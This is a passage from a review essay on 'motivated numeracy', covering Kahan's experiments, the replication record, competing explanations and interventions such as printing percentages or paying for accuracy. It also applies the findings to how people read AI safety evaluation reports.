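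Numeracy had no detectable effect on the bias, but this experiment was poorly suited to detecting one. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants and could afford only 746. The average participant got 5.4 of the seven numeracy questions right, so the test could hardly distinguish people with good numeracy from those with very good numeracy. Kahan and Peters's complaint about too little spread in numeracy fully applies here. All participants also spent ten minutes researching their topic online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they approached it.

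Nurse and Grant tested Kahan's theory on climate change in Australia and found the pattern it predicts. Theirs is the only successful independent replication that Stagnaro and colleagues list, and it shows that the pattern can appear outside the original laboratory, country and issue. But the sample was only 504 people. With the original design and a sample of that size, an estimated interaction would have to exceed about 24 points to be statistically significant, so a significant result probably overstates the effect.

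In the 2024 study *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, participants judged two fictional studies, and their judgments tended to follow their attitudes. More numerate participants were better at telling the two studies' results apart. The researchers' analysis was inconclusive about whether numeracy changed how strongly attitudes biased people's judgments.

### Tables on which skill had little to correct

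Kahan's explanation applies only when the obvious answer is wrong and numerate people can discover that it is. If either condition is missing, a failure to find motivated numeracy is weaker evidence against the explanation.

An American experiment on table difficulty gave each of 1,202 people six tables, two with results that liberals would welcome, two with results that conservatives would welcome, and two with no political content. Some people got easy versions with round numbers and row totals, and others got harder ones. At every level of difficulty, people did worse when the results went against their politics. More numerate people did better on every kind of table, but neither numeracy nor difficulty changed the size of the gap between welcome and unwelcome results.

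However, the researchers had constructed the tables incorrectly. Comparing the two numbers in the top row, one of the shortcuts that had misled Kahan's participants, always gave the correct answer. Numerate people therefore never got a wrong answer from it that suited their views and that they could leave uncorrected, so the experiment could not recreate the conditions in which Kahan had found his effect.

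This study is better evidence about the bias itself. If people also misread unwelcome data in tables with round numbers, where a simple shortcut works, then hard arithmetic cannot be the whole reason they misread it. The sample leaned liberal, with 51% on the left and 29% on the right, but people on both sides showed the bias.

In the last days of October 2020, just before the presidential election, Maguire and colleagues asked Americans to read one table about skin cream and one about the pandemic. The pandemic topics were lockdowns, masks, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. They expected Republicans and Democrats to read the pandemic tables differently, but found no significant difference on any of the four topics.

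On these tables too, more and less numerate people were about equally likely to answer correctly (an odds ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no difference). Numerate participants had no advantage that political loyalty could have taken away, so the absence of an interaction is weak evidence about what happens when skill does help. People's expectations mattered far more. When a table showed that a dry cough was less common with COVID-19 than with flu, 91% misread it.

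This study is still the main exception to the finding that people misread politically unwelcome data. It had 1,500 participants and a topic on which the parties bitterly disagreed, so neither a small sample nor an uncontroversial topic explains the result. Political bias in reading data is common in these experiments, but it does not always appear when the public is divided on the topic.

### Counting the replications

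Reviewers have differed widely on how often Kahan's result has been reproduced. In 2020 Connor and colleagues listed four main attempts and described all four as successes. In 2023 Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results, and their own attempt also failed.

The four studies on the earlier list were Kahan and Peters's own replication, Nurse and Grant's, and two more from the United States. Washburn and Skitka (2018) tested 1,347 people on issues that included guns, health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage, and found the effect among both liberals and conservatives. Khanna and Sood (2018) ran three studies on firearms regulation. Part of the difference between the two counts comes from newer studies that failed to repeat the result.

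Another part is probably a matter of definition. Connor and colleagues wrote of their own experiment, "We reproduce the motivated numeracy effect", and added in the same sentence that highly numerate people were not more polarised. They were using the term for the bias in general. Under the usual definition, which requires numeracy to widen the gap, their experiment failed to replicate the effect. A study they list as a success may therefore show only that people misread unwelcome data. Brandt's first requirement for a convincing replication had been that researchers define exactly which effect they mean to repeat, since the rest of the design depends on it.

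The evidence for the two claims is very unequal. Nine of the ten studies in the table found that people were less accurate on unwelcome results. These nine covered several countries and topics from refugees to taxation, and the best American estimate of the gap is about 9 points. The gaps in Kahan's gun experiment were far larger, at 25 and 45 points, partly because he compared people who were clearly on one side or the other, and perhaps partly because first estimates tend to be high.

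Two of the ten attempts found that numeracy widened the gap, one by Kahan's own group and the other in a sample of about 500 people. Several of the other eight could not have detected a moderate effect, so counting results alone would be unfair to Kahan. But Persson, Stagnaro and McKenna and their colleagues each tested more than twice as many people as the original experiment, and none of them found that numerate people were generally more biased either. Where later studies hint that numeracy affects the gap, they suggest a narrower gap about as often as a wider one.

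The effect may still be real but small, or it may depend on conditions nobody has yet identified. A commenter on Gelman's post guessed in 2017 that motivated numeracy was "at best small-ish and variable", and the later evidence fits that guess. Kahan and Peters's successful replication is the main reason not to conclude that the effect is exactly zero.

A meta-analysis could narrow this down by combining the studies' estimates rather than their conclusions, but we found no meta-analysis and no new replication from 2025 or 2026. Stagnaro, Maguire, and Yu and Opfer have all posted data online that a meta-analysis could use. Anyone conducting one would have to put the numeracy tests on a common scale and decide whether politics, worldview or prior attitude determines which results were welcome.

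## Why numeracy might widen or narrow the gap

Kahan expected *d*, the interaction between numeracy and a welcome result, to be positive, because numerate people can use their skill selectively. If people misread unwelcome data mainly because they reason badly, *d* should be negative. If numerate people differ from others in what they expect a table to show, *d* could have either sign, even if people's wishes don't affect how they read it.

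### Stopping at a convenient answer

Careful calculation is tiring, so Kahan and colleagues assume that people do it only when they see some advantage in it. Readers who like the shortcut's wrong answer to the gun table stop there. Those who dislike it look again, and mainly the numerate among them then find the correct answer. Numeracy therefore raises accuracy when the correct answer is welcome and does little when it is unwelcome, which makes *d* positive.

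This can happen without anyone explaining away evidence. On Kahan's account, numerate people who got the unwelcome gun tables wrong never saw what the tables showed, and those who got the welcome tables right had done the arithmetic. His account differs from the more familiar idea that clever people are better at arguing against evidence they dislike, because a person has to see what a table shows before explaining it away. The political scientists Taber and Lodge relied on the more familiar idea when they predicted that knowledgeable people would be more biased, as Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) note in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*.

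Participants might instead have ignored the numbers and chosen their party's answer. Kahan and colleagues reply that less numerate people would then have done as well as numerate people when the correct result suited their politics, because choosing their party's answer takes no arithmetic. In their model, about 52% of less numerate people got those results right, compared with 79% of the very numerate.

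If numerate people stop thinking once they reach a convenient answer, their numeracy should help them little on tables with unwelcome results. In Stagnaro's national sample, it helped as much on those tables as on tables with welcome results. McKenna and Dunning also found no link between effort and the size of the bias. These results are strong evidence against selective effort as a general explanation. Selective effort may still occur on some topics, and the average could hide it if less numerate people offset it by relying more on party loyalty when they cannot read the table.

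### Why Kahan calls this rational

Kahan and colleagues conclude that it makes sense for individuals to interpret evidence in whatever way keeps them in agreement with their group, because one citizen's opinion can affect friendships but not crime or the climate. They also conclude that the best reasoners should be the best at this. They call it "expressive rationality" because such beliefs mainly serve to express a person's identity. This can be disastrous for society, because a democracy whose citizens all reason this way will be slow to agree on facts that affect everyone.

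The argument applies only to questions where a person's answer has come to signal which group they belong to. Kahan and colleagues think such questions are rare. They point out that Americans had not divided along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. On questions like that, they expect people with more scientific skill to use it to get the right answer.

*Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, a blog post, objects to the word "rational" and suggests that people who reason well only when it helps their cause show too little rationality. Part of this disagreement is verbal, because Kahan is talking about whether a belief serves a person's interests, which it can do without following the evidence. But Glüer-Pagin and Spectre doubt that such reasoning always serves people's interests either. Scepticism about COVID vaccines became a badge of membership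 in some conservative American groups, and people who refused vaccination to stay loyal were risking their lives.

### Poor reasoning as the cause

Kahan and colleagues set out to challenge the view that people rely too much on quick intuition and that slower thinking would correct the resulting mistakes. On this view, intuition exaggerates vivid dangers and favours evidence that confirms what people already feel.

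Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that poor understanding may divide people by party because those who cannot interpret a table may fall back on strong beliefs they already hold, which differ between the parties. People who can interpret the table have less need to do this, so the gap between the parties should shrink as numeracy rises.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Why Do People Fall for Fake News*, are similarly hopeful. They argue that reasoning usually leads people towards accurate beliefs, even about politics, and recommend training people to think more critically. Kahan and colleagues also value such training but do not expect it to settle disputes over facts that have come to signify group membership. They would rather prevent facts from gaining that significance in the first place. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*,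 examined a range of controversial scientific issues. They found surprisingly little disagreement between the parties, and only weak evidence that better reasoners disagreed more.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) ran a more direct test in *Bayesian or biased?*, using two online studies with about 1,500 Americans in total. Participants rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true, for example that wages rose during President Obama's last four years in office. After each rating they saw the word TRUE or FALSE. In the first study, they knew this signal was right two times in three. They later rated every statement again. Tappin and colleagues compared the new ratings with those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. For instance, someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%.

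People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up closer to the correct figure in both studies, although the relationship was modest. Low scorers tended to move too far on unwelcome signals and not far enough on welcome ones, and high scorers mostly avoided this bias. High scorers therefore responded more to welcome signals, relative to unwelcome ones, than low scorers did. This produced a positive, statistically significant interaction that resembles Kahan's effect. So a positive *d* can mean that better reasoners are less biased, if the others are biased against welcome answers. That cannot explain Kahan's result, because his less numerate participants already favoured welcome answers.

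These studies support the general claim that good reasoners handle political evidence better. They are a weaker test of selective effort, because a one-word signal doesn't invite a mistake that a skilled reader could leave uncorrected. Tappin and colleagues also warn that the statements they used were less politically entrenched than gun control, where bias might be stronger.

The national sample only partly supports this view. Numerate people were more accurate on tables with unwelcome results, but the gap was no smaller among them.

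### What people already thought likely

The same three researchers raise a different problem in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). In experiments like Kahan's, researchers randomly assign people to see the same evidence presented as supporting either one conclusion or its opposite. People tend to expect the results they would like, so swapping the column headings changes both whether a result is welcome and whether it is surprising. The experiment cannot show which of the two affected the answers.

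Surprise affects reasoning even when people have no stake in the conclusion. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) describes belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument valid more often when one agrees with its conclusion, even a conclusion as mundane as "Roses are living things". *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments in which people's prior beliefs affected their ratings of political arguments more than the quality of the arguments did.

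Checking arithmetic against expectations can be sensible. A shopkeeper who calculates that the till holds a million pounds should suspect a mistake. In Kahan's experiment, expectations about handgun bans were no help because the researchers had chosen the headings at random, but participants did not know that.

Suppose that a reader's own calculation is right with probability *r*, and that before looking the reader gave the true result probability *p*. The reader calculates and gets the true result. If it is true, the chance of getting that answer was *r*. If it were false, the reader could have got it only by mistake, with probability 1 − *r*. Bayes' rule then gives the reader's confidence in the correct calculation:

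confidence = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*))

A less numerate reader with *r* = 0.75 who gave the true result a 20% chance would have a confidence of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20), or 0.43, in the correct calculation. A more numerate reader with the same expectation and *r* = 0.9 would reach 0.69. To calculate the gap, we also need the confidence of readers who had expected the true result.

| Reader | *r* | Confidence in an unexpected true result | Confidence in an expected true result | Gap |
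|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less numerate, *p* = 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| More numerate, same expectations | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| More numerate, *p* = 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

If both readers have the same expectations, greater numeracy narrows the gap by 21 points. If the more numerate reader also has stronger expectations, their gap is 18 points wider than the less numerate reader's, even though neither wants a particular result. A reader who picks the answer that now seems more likely will trust the calculation only if *r* is higher than their earlier confidence in the opposite result. With *r* at 0.9, they will trust it if that confidence was 0.8, but not if it was 0.95.

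The formula assumes that readers know how reliable they are, but many do not. Ordinary participants in Kahan's experiment read the skin-cream table correctly only about 31% of the time, so anyone who had known this would have done better by reversing their answer.

Numerate people may have stronger expectations. On many disputed facts, opposing partisans disagree most when they are well educated or good at reasoning. Tappin and colleagues' examples include climate change, fracking and vaccine safety. Numerate people may have read more about such topics, or more from their own side. This explanation also fits Yu and Opfer's finding that numeracy mattered when they defined welcome results by prior attitudes.

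Adding a wish to the example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (2020) describes a model in which people multiply the usual terms in Bayes' rule by an extra one for how attractive a belief is. The more numerate reader who began at 20% has odds of 9 to 4 in favour of the true result after calculating. If that result is unwelcome and the wish cuts the odds to about a fifth, they become 9 to 19, a probability of 0.32. The reader who began at 5% and had no wish ends with the same confidence.

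Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, accepts that people with different expectations can disagree over the same evidence without bias. But he argues that group loyalty may shape both their expectations and how they weigh new evidence, and that an experiment can reveal this by changing what a conclusion means to people. In one experiment he describes, supporters of free markets rated evidence of global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, which might make limits on emissions unnecessary. Opponents of free markets found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading that stricter limits were needed. Prior belief does not easily explain this result, because an article about geoengineering gives people little reason to change their minds about whether the planet is warming. A dislike of regulation might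 explain it just as well as group loyalty does.

*The Fake News Effect* (2020) separates wishes from expectations in another way. Participants guessed the answer to a factual question, choosing a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then read a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether the message came from a truthful source or a false one. Since they had thought both messages equally likely, neither should have affected their trust in the source. But they trusted messages more when the messages suited their politics. This is good evidence that wishes matter, though participants did not have to interpret a table.

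Adjusting for prior beliefs reduced the average gap in the national sample only slightly, but the adjustment is imperfect. A rough measure of prior beliefs leaves some of their effect in the gap. And if people formed those beliefs because they wanted them to be true, adjusting for them also removes some of the effect of wishful thinking. As Williams points out, these experiments do not show where people's prior beliefs came from.

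### Whether selective effort is motivated reasoning

Kahan defines motivated reasoning as unconsciously fitting one's assessment of facts to some goal other than the truth. In politics, this means giving evidence more or less weight according to whether it suits one's group. The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre found no step in his explanation of the numeracy effect that meets this definition.

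A numerate reader who dislikes what the data first seem to show does the same arithmetic as someone reading the skin-cream version, and gets the right answer. Wanting a different result gives the reader a reason to calculate but does not distort the calculation. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre call this motivation to reason, which is different from motivated reasoning.

It is harder to explain why numerate readers don't check a first impression they like. Kahan argues that they have no reason to calculate because nothing threatens them. But the skin-cream problem doesn't threaten anyone either, and numerate people often do calculate when they are given it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that something must discourage numerate people from checking a convenient answer about guns.

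The philosopher Neil Levy suggested that able people recognise the threatening answer and hold back from careful thought. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reply that able people would have to do the calculation before they could recognise the answer. They suggest instead that people may avoid calculating on political topics for fear of what they might find, as someone might avoid a newspaper likely to carry bad news. Less numerate people would have the same fear. This too would be a reason not to think, and it would not distort the thinking itself.

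There are at least two other possibilities. Kahan and colleagues mention that the "gratification" of seeing one's views confirmed may make people more likely to take a shortcut, in which case they would stop searching sooner at a pleasing answer than at a neutral one. Prior belief could also make them stop sooner, even if the answer gave them no pleasure. Suppose readers think that their first impression of a table is right 75% of the time. By the formula above, they will be 92% sure of an impression they expected, 75% sure of one about a skin cream, and 43% sure of one that surprised them. If doubt makes people check, they will check surprising impressions most and expected ones least. Because the first impression was always wrong, numerate people should be most accurate when the correct gun result is welcome, less accurate on skin cream, and least accurate when the correct gun result is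 unwelcome. The figures for very numerate participants in Kahan's model, 79%, 64% and 33%, follow that order.

Whether selective effort counts as motivated reasoning depends partly on the definition. Under the broad definition it does, because someone who stops checking because they like the answer is letting the conclusion they want shape how they process evidence. The objection is more serious for the experiment's value as evidence. If the numeracy effect can arise without distorted reasoning, finding it would not show that group loyalty distorts how people weigh facts. The failure to replicate it does not rule out that distortion either, and counts only against the claim that numerate people are more affected.

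### Readers whose stake is a job

A salary or a release date is a different kind of stake from standing in a political group, and Kahan's theory would not cover someone who only wants a bonus. His argument that bias can be rational also assumes that a mistaken belief does the believer no harm, but a manager who wrongly approves a dangerous product may lose a career over it. Identity could still matter at work, because Kahan and colleagues treat party as only one indicator of the groups people care about. Staff who share a moral mission might come to treat confidence in their company's product as a sign of loyalty.

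People can be selective about what they check even when no group loyalty is involved. In an invented example, a team tests 100 AI models, 50 safe and 50 dangerous. Its first analysis is wrong about one in five models of each kind, so 10 safe models look dangerous and 10 dangerous ones look safe. The team hopes for good news and rechecks only the alarming results. A highly skilled team finds all 10 false alarms and a less skilled one finds five, but neither finds any of the 10 dangerous models that looked safe, because neither rechecks them.

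The skilled team correctly judges 100% of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones, while the less skilled team correctly judges 90% and 80%. Skill made the team more accurate overall and doubled the gap from 10 points to 20, though nobody miscalculated on purpose or rejected a result they understood. A team that hoped to find danger and rechecked only reassuring results would make the opposite mistakes. Some philosophers whom Glüer-Pagin and Spectre cite argue that a belief can be unjustified if its holder failed to gather easily available evidence, a standard that seems especially fair to apply to people whose job is to check.

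Williams offers a theory that fits many professionals better than identity protection does. He argues that people who have a reason to advocate for a conclusion come to believe it. In experiments he cites, this happened even when researchers assigned the conclusion at random and participants had no other interest in it. Employees who must defend a product to customers or regulators are in a similar position, as are campaigners who must persuade people of a danger. These campaigners might be drawn to alarming results without wanting them to be true.

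Good advocates stay close to the facts, because obvious falsehoods are unpersuasive. Williams describes a study from the Iraq war in which Democrats and Republicans came to agree on the number of American casualties but disagreed about whether it was high or low. A professional might likewise read a table correctly and then argue about what it means, and Kahan's task could not have detected this. Williams makes no specific prediction about numeracy.

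Poor reasoning is less likely to explain the gap among readers who are good with numbers, although they can still make mistakes outside their specialty. Prior beliefs can explain it as well for them as for other readers, and experience may strengthen those beliefs. An engineer who has worked with a model for months could have good reason to give an alarming result only a 5% chance.

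## Experiments that change the presentation or the incentives

Several teams have tried to help people read tables like Kahan's, either by changing how the data look or by paying for right answers. Suppose people read welcome results correctly 50% of the time and unwelcome ones 30% of the time, so that the bias is 20 points. A clearer layout that lifts those figures to 70% and 50% raises accuracy by 20 points but leaves the bias unchanged. A confusing layout that lowers accuracy on welcome results to 30% removes the bias but makes people less accurate overall. Researchers therefore have to report both accuracy and bias.

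Yu and Opfer drew the data on number lines. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, explained the calculation in one experiment and printed percentages in the table in another. Ballarini and Sloman made some of their students consider competing readings of the data before answering. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, offered a dollar for the right answer, and Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, offered ten cents.

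| Change | People analysed | Correct answers (%) | Gap between welcome and unwelcome (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lines | 1,000 | 43 → 56 | No detectable change |
| Worked calculation below the table | 323 | 53 → 63 | 21 → 11, possibly chance |
| Percentages in the table | 317 | 51 → 72 | 26 → 8 |
| Competing readings, more numerate students | 55 in both student rows | 43 → 68 | 25 → 3 |
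| Competing readings, less numerate students | | 28 → 13 | 26 → 11 |
| One dollar, offered before the table | 3,050 | 42 → 42 | 11 → 3, possibly chance |
| Ten cents, offered after the table | 1,290 | 48 → 50 | 13 → 5, possibly chance |

The gaps cover only political topics. Most combine figures that the articles give separately for each side, and the gaps for the dollar come from the article's regression.

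### Number lines

Yu and Opfer represented each group of cities with a line of the same length. They shaded the share of cities where crime fell in green and the share where it rose in red, so that readers could compare two lengths instead of dividing. The abstract describes the result as "75 percent greater accuracy", but this figure is the increase in the odds of a correct answer. The share of correct answers rose by 13 points, or about 30%, to 56%, which is still not much better than guessing.

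The lines improved people's accuracy equally for skin cream and guns, and for welcome and unwelcome results, so they did not reduce bias.

Yu and Opfer registered their hypotheses after collecting and analysing data from 429 of the 1,000 participants, so the registration gives weaker protection than usual. This matters little for the gain from number lines, which is large and precise (the odds of a correct answer rose by between 35% and 128%), but more for the finding that numeracy did not widen the gap between the parties.

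They found the wider gap in an unplanned analysis that used prior attitudes instead. It appeared with both lines and tables, and for both skin cream and guns. People's friends are unlikely to care what they think of a skin cream, so this looks more like an effect of expectations than of group loyalty.

But the numeracy results in this sample are strange. When the right answer was "decrease", more numerate participants did worse than less numerate ones, even on the skin-cream data. This may be because careless participants ticked the first statement, which was the "decrease" one. On average, participants also read gun data about equally well whether it agreed with their prior attitude (50% correct) or contradicted it (52%). If the advantage for data that agreed with them grew with numeracy but averaged near zero, the less numerate participants must have read contradictory data better than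 data that agreed with them, which no theory in this debate predicts.

### Percentages in the table

Gustafsson and colleagues recruited 974 people in Britain for their first experiment and 1,004 for their second. The political table covered German towns, some of which had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms, and participants judged whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen. The researchers measured right-wing authoritarianism, a scale of attitudes towards authority and tradition, and compared only people well above or below the average, who together made up about a third of each sample. Everyone saw the same table twice, with help the second time.

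The first experiment helped participants by showing them a few lines of working for each group, for example that support for extremism had increased in 181 of 242 towns, or 75%. Accuracy rose by 10 points. The bias roughly halved, but the fall was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.53).

In the second experiment, the researchers put percentages in the table's cells, next to the counts. Accuracy rose by 21 points and bias fell by about 18, and this time the test was significant (*p* = 0.013). The largest change was among highly authoritarian people who saw the unwelcome result. In the first experiment 31% of them read it correctly, and in the second 62% did. Accuracy on the welcome result stayed at 64%, so the bias in this group fell because more people read the unwelcome data correctly.

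The explanation in the first experiment had already included all four percentages, so the two kinds of help differed mainly in where readers found them. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many people skipped the text, which is plausible, but with about 40 people in each group, the difference between a 10-point fall and an 18-point fall could easily be chance. No group saw the table twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Yu and Opfer's study has a similar weakness. People who had already seen the number lines read an ordinary table correctly 50% of the time, compared with 43% for people who started with the table, but practice alone might explain the difference.

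More numerate people were much more accurate in both British experiments. Their accuracy fell more than other people's when the topic was political, but they were not detectably more biased.

Khanna and Sood also used percentages, in a table about raising the minimum wage, and most participants read it correctly (87% in one study and 77% in another). Without payment, opponents of a higher minimum wage were right 89% of the time when the result was welcome and 62% when it was not. Part of that gap probably arose because the table that cast the policy in a bad light was easier, since supporters also did better on it (87% against 76%). Comparing the two sides on the same table, as Kahan and colleagues did, gives an average gap of about 8 points (±6), which is a modest bias.

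These results are consistent with the American experiment on table difficulty, in which round numbers did not reduce bias. Round numbers make division easier, but readers still have to realise that they should divide, whereas with percentages the division is already done.

Readers can also interpret a range of uncertainty to suit their views. Gustafsson and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Dieckmann and others, in which people read a forecast that a law allowing concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. Supporters of gun rights were more likely to think the high figures probable, while people less favourable to guns leaned towards the low ones. In a follow-up, the researchers added a picture showing that the middle values were the most likely, and the bias shrank substantially. Readers of AI evaluation reports could interpret error bars with the same bias.

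### Competing readings of the data

Ballarini and Sloman studied 76 students at Brown University, 55 of whom were in the main analysis. Half the students just said which conclusion the data supported. The others first chose the interpretation that best explained the data. When the data were in a table, the options were the two common shortcuts, the correct comparison of ratios, and a space to write in another interpretation.

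Among more numerate students, accuracy rose by 25 points and the bias almost disappeared. They could recognise the right method when they saw it, even for a result they disliked. They evidently had the skill to go further, which fits Kahan's idea that numerate people stop at a convenient answer.

Less numerate students also became less biased, but only because they did worse. Just 13% of their answers were right, and with average accuracy that low, the gap that measures bias can be at most 26 points.

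The study is too small to settle much. Students who saw the competing readings also scored somewhat higher on the numeracy test, and about a third of the more numerate students in that group suspected the study was about bias. The students also read scatterplots and got at least 91% of them right on every topic, including immigration and police searches. Ballarini and Sloman left these out of the analysis because there were too few mistakes to study.

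### Payment for correct answers

In May 2021, Chung and colleagues showed 3,050 Americans a table comparing COVID-19 cases in cities with and without mask mandates. Before showing it, they told two-thirds of the participants that a correct answer would earn a dollar. The study's *Online Appendix* reports that 42% of people were right whether or not they could earn the money.

Payment may have reduced the bias, by an estimated 8 points or so (±10) for someone of average numeracy, so the true reduction could be anything from nothing to most of the bias. The gap was also wider among more numerate people, by 12 points without payment (*p* = 0.07) and 10 with it (*p* = 0.02). Chung and colleagues' planned test used only the unpaid group, so they concluded that they had not reproduced Kahan's effect. However, these figures support the effect more than most later results do.

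The wording of the question may explain why money had so little effect. According to the appendix, participants chose between statements that cities with a mask mandate "saw an INCREASE" or "saw a DECREASE" in cases. Unlike Kahan's statements, these did not compare the two groups of cities. If cases rose in most cities of both kinds, as crime did in one of Kahan's tables, a careful reader could defend answering "increase" even though cities with mandates did better. Neither money nor skill helps much when two answers are defensible, which may also be why numeracy hardly improved overall accuracy in this study.

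The order of the questions made more difference than the dollar payment. About half the participants took the six-question numeracy test before seeing the table, and they answered correctly about 7 percentage points more often than those who took it afterwards. Unpaid participants showed a clear bias only when the test came after the table. Doing some arithmetic first may have made people more likely to calculate, although the difference in bias between the two orders is uncertain.

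Khanna and Sood mentioned their ten-cent payment only after participants had seen the gun table and could no longer return to it, so it could change what people reported but not how they had read the data. Payment removed the bias among opponents of concealed carrying, from 14 points to slightly below zero, but not among supporters, whose bias was 12 points without payment and 14 with it. A third study, which used only unwelcome gun results, found a weaker version of the same pattern. Averaged over both sides, payment cut the bias by about 8 points (±11), close to Chung's estimate. Together, the two estimates suggest that payment modestly reduces bias, though neither shows this alone.

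Some people who seem to misread a table may have understood it and given the answer they prefer, which Khanna and Sood call "motivated responding". If so, Kahan's task somewhat exaggerates how badly people read unwelcome data.

Payment has worked better in some other tasks. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found that both money and on-screen appeals for accuracy reduced party differences in what Americans reported about the economy. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) describes four experiments with 3,364 people. Payment cut party bias in judging news headlines by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other side. But Peterson and Iyengar (2022), who offered up to a dollar a question in July 2020, found that payment had little effect on Americans' answers about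 COVID-19.

People who already know or half-know a fact can report it more honestly when they have a reason to, but people who cannot read a contingency table will not learn how just because they are offered a dollar. Other researchers have tried social pressure instead of money, by asking politicians to justify their answers or having officials discuss the data in groups.

### Laying out test results

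The best-supported advice for presenting test results is to print the rates that readers need to compare. In the safety-patch example, a report would state the 77% and 86% improvement rates instead of making readers calculate them from the four counts. The experiments show that this helps the general public. The benefit to AI researchers is an inference. They can easily do the division, but if numerate people do stop at a convenient answer, printing the rates would help them too, because they would no longer have to decide whether to check.

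The counts should stay in the table, as they did in Gustafsson's second experiment. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether 86% means 90 agents out of 105 or six out of seven, and so cannot judge how easily chance could have produced the difference. A report could also name the tempting misreading and explain why it is wrong. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a few dozen students, but the students who benefited were the numerate ones, who are more like readers of evaluation reports.

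A clear table may get people to admit what an unwelcome study found, but it may also make them harsher about the study's methods. In Khanna and Sood's gun studies, people rated the research more highly when they welcomed its result. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap was 0.42 of a point when the researchers had offered payment and 0.08 when they had not. The difference between those two figures could be chance, but the concern is reasonable.

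Whoever writes the report also chooses which rates to print, and may have a stake in the choice. For example, a developer could make a new model look safer by comparing it with an unusually unsafe old one, which could mislead even readers who read the percentages correctly. One safeguard, which none of these experiments tested, would be to fix the layout and the comparisons before anyone sees the results, as researchers do when they preregister a study.

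## Experiments with officials, politicians and judges

Regulators read evidence as part of their job, and many have a formal duty to read it fairly. Britain's civil service code lists objectivity and impartiality among its four core values. The experiments that come closest to testing whether regulators meet that duty studied development officials, local politicians, judges and government risk analysts.

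### Development officials and the minimum wage

*Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and of the UK's Department for International Development (DfID), which then managed Britain's foreign aid. Of those invited, 43% took part at the World Bank and 72% at DfID, which are high rates for a survey of this kind.

All the staff saw the same four numbers that Kahan had used. For about a fifth of them, the numbers were about skin cream. For the rest, the numbers compared localities that had raised the minimum wage with localities that had not, showing in how many of each the incomes of the poorest 40% had risen or fallen four years later. The researchers used the minimum wage instead of gun control because they expected development staff to disagree about it more.

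The staff read the skin-cream table correctly 65% of the time, about as often as Kahan's model predicts for Americans in the top tenth for numeracy. On the minimum wage they were right only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Part of this 20-point drop may come from the wording. Unlike the skin-cream statements, the minimum-wage statements did not compare the two groups. In one version of the table, incomes rose in three-quarters of the localities that raised the minimum wage, but the researchers counted "fall" as correct because incomes rose in an even larger share of the localities that did not. Chung's experiment on mask mandates also used statements that did not compare the groups.

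Comparing people who read the same version largely avoids the problem. Staff placed their views on a ten-point scale, from wanting more equal incomes to wanting larger differences as an incentive for effort. Each step towards the second view made a correct answer 1.4 percentage points more likely when the data showed a higher minimum wage hurting the poor, and 1.6 points less likely when the data showed it helping them. Over the whole scale, which is nine steps, these effects add up to about 13 and 14 points, but two colleagues four steps apart would differ by only about 6.

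These officials were biased on a subject close to their work, but less so than the Americans who read Kahan's gun tables. The evidence is moderate, with both *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Views on redistribution had no detectable effect on how staff read the skin-cream table, but only about 240 people read each version, too few to rule out an effect as large as the one for wages.

### Discussing the table with a colleague

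Banuri and his co-authors then tested discussion as a remedy. At an annual retreat, 81 DfID economists answered the minimum-wage question alone in the morning and again in pairs in the afternoon, after a short discussion. Accuracy rose by 12%.

Banuri and colleagues call the table a "eureka" problem, meaning that people recognise the right answer once somebody announces it. If that were always true, a pair would get it right whenever either member had found the answer. Suppose half of the economists were right when they worked alone. The chance that a random pair includes at least one of them is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%, so discussion should have added 25 percentage points. The gain was no more than about half of that, which suggests that people with the right answer often failed to persuade their partners.

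Even the 12% may not be due to discussion. There was no control group that answered alone both times, so some of the economists may have done better just because it was their second attempt. The researchers also pooled the two versions of the table, so the figure measures overall accuracy and doesn't show whether the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results narrowed.

Discussion seems to have helped more with another bias. According to the World Bank's *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases* (2018), staff considered a $500 million project that was unlikely to achieve anything. They put their chance of releasing the remaining money at 40% when the project had used 30% of its budget, and at 49% when it had used 70%. This tendency disappeared when staff worked in pairs. Regulators who have spent years on an approval process might feel a similar pull.

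### Danish councillors and public services

Danish town councils run schools, roads and care for the elderly, and their members disagree about how much of this work to give to private companies. In November 2014 a Danish team invited all 2,445 of the country's councillors to answer a survey, and 954 did. Two years later, 1,006 members of the public answered the same questions.

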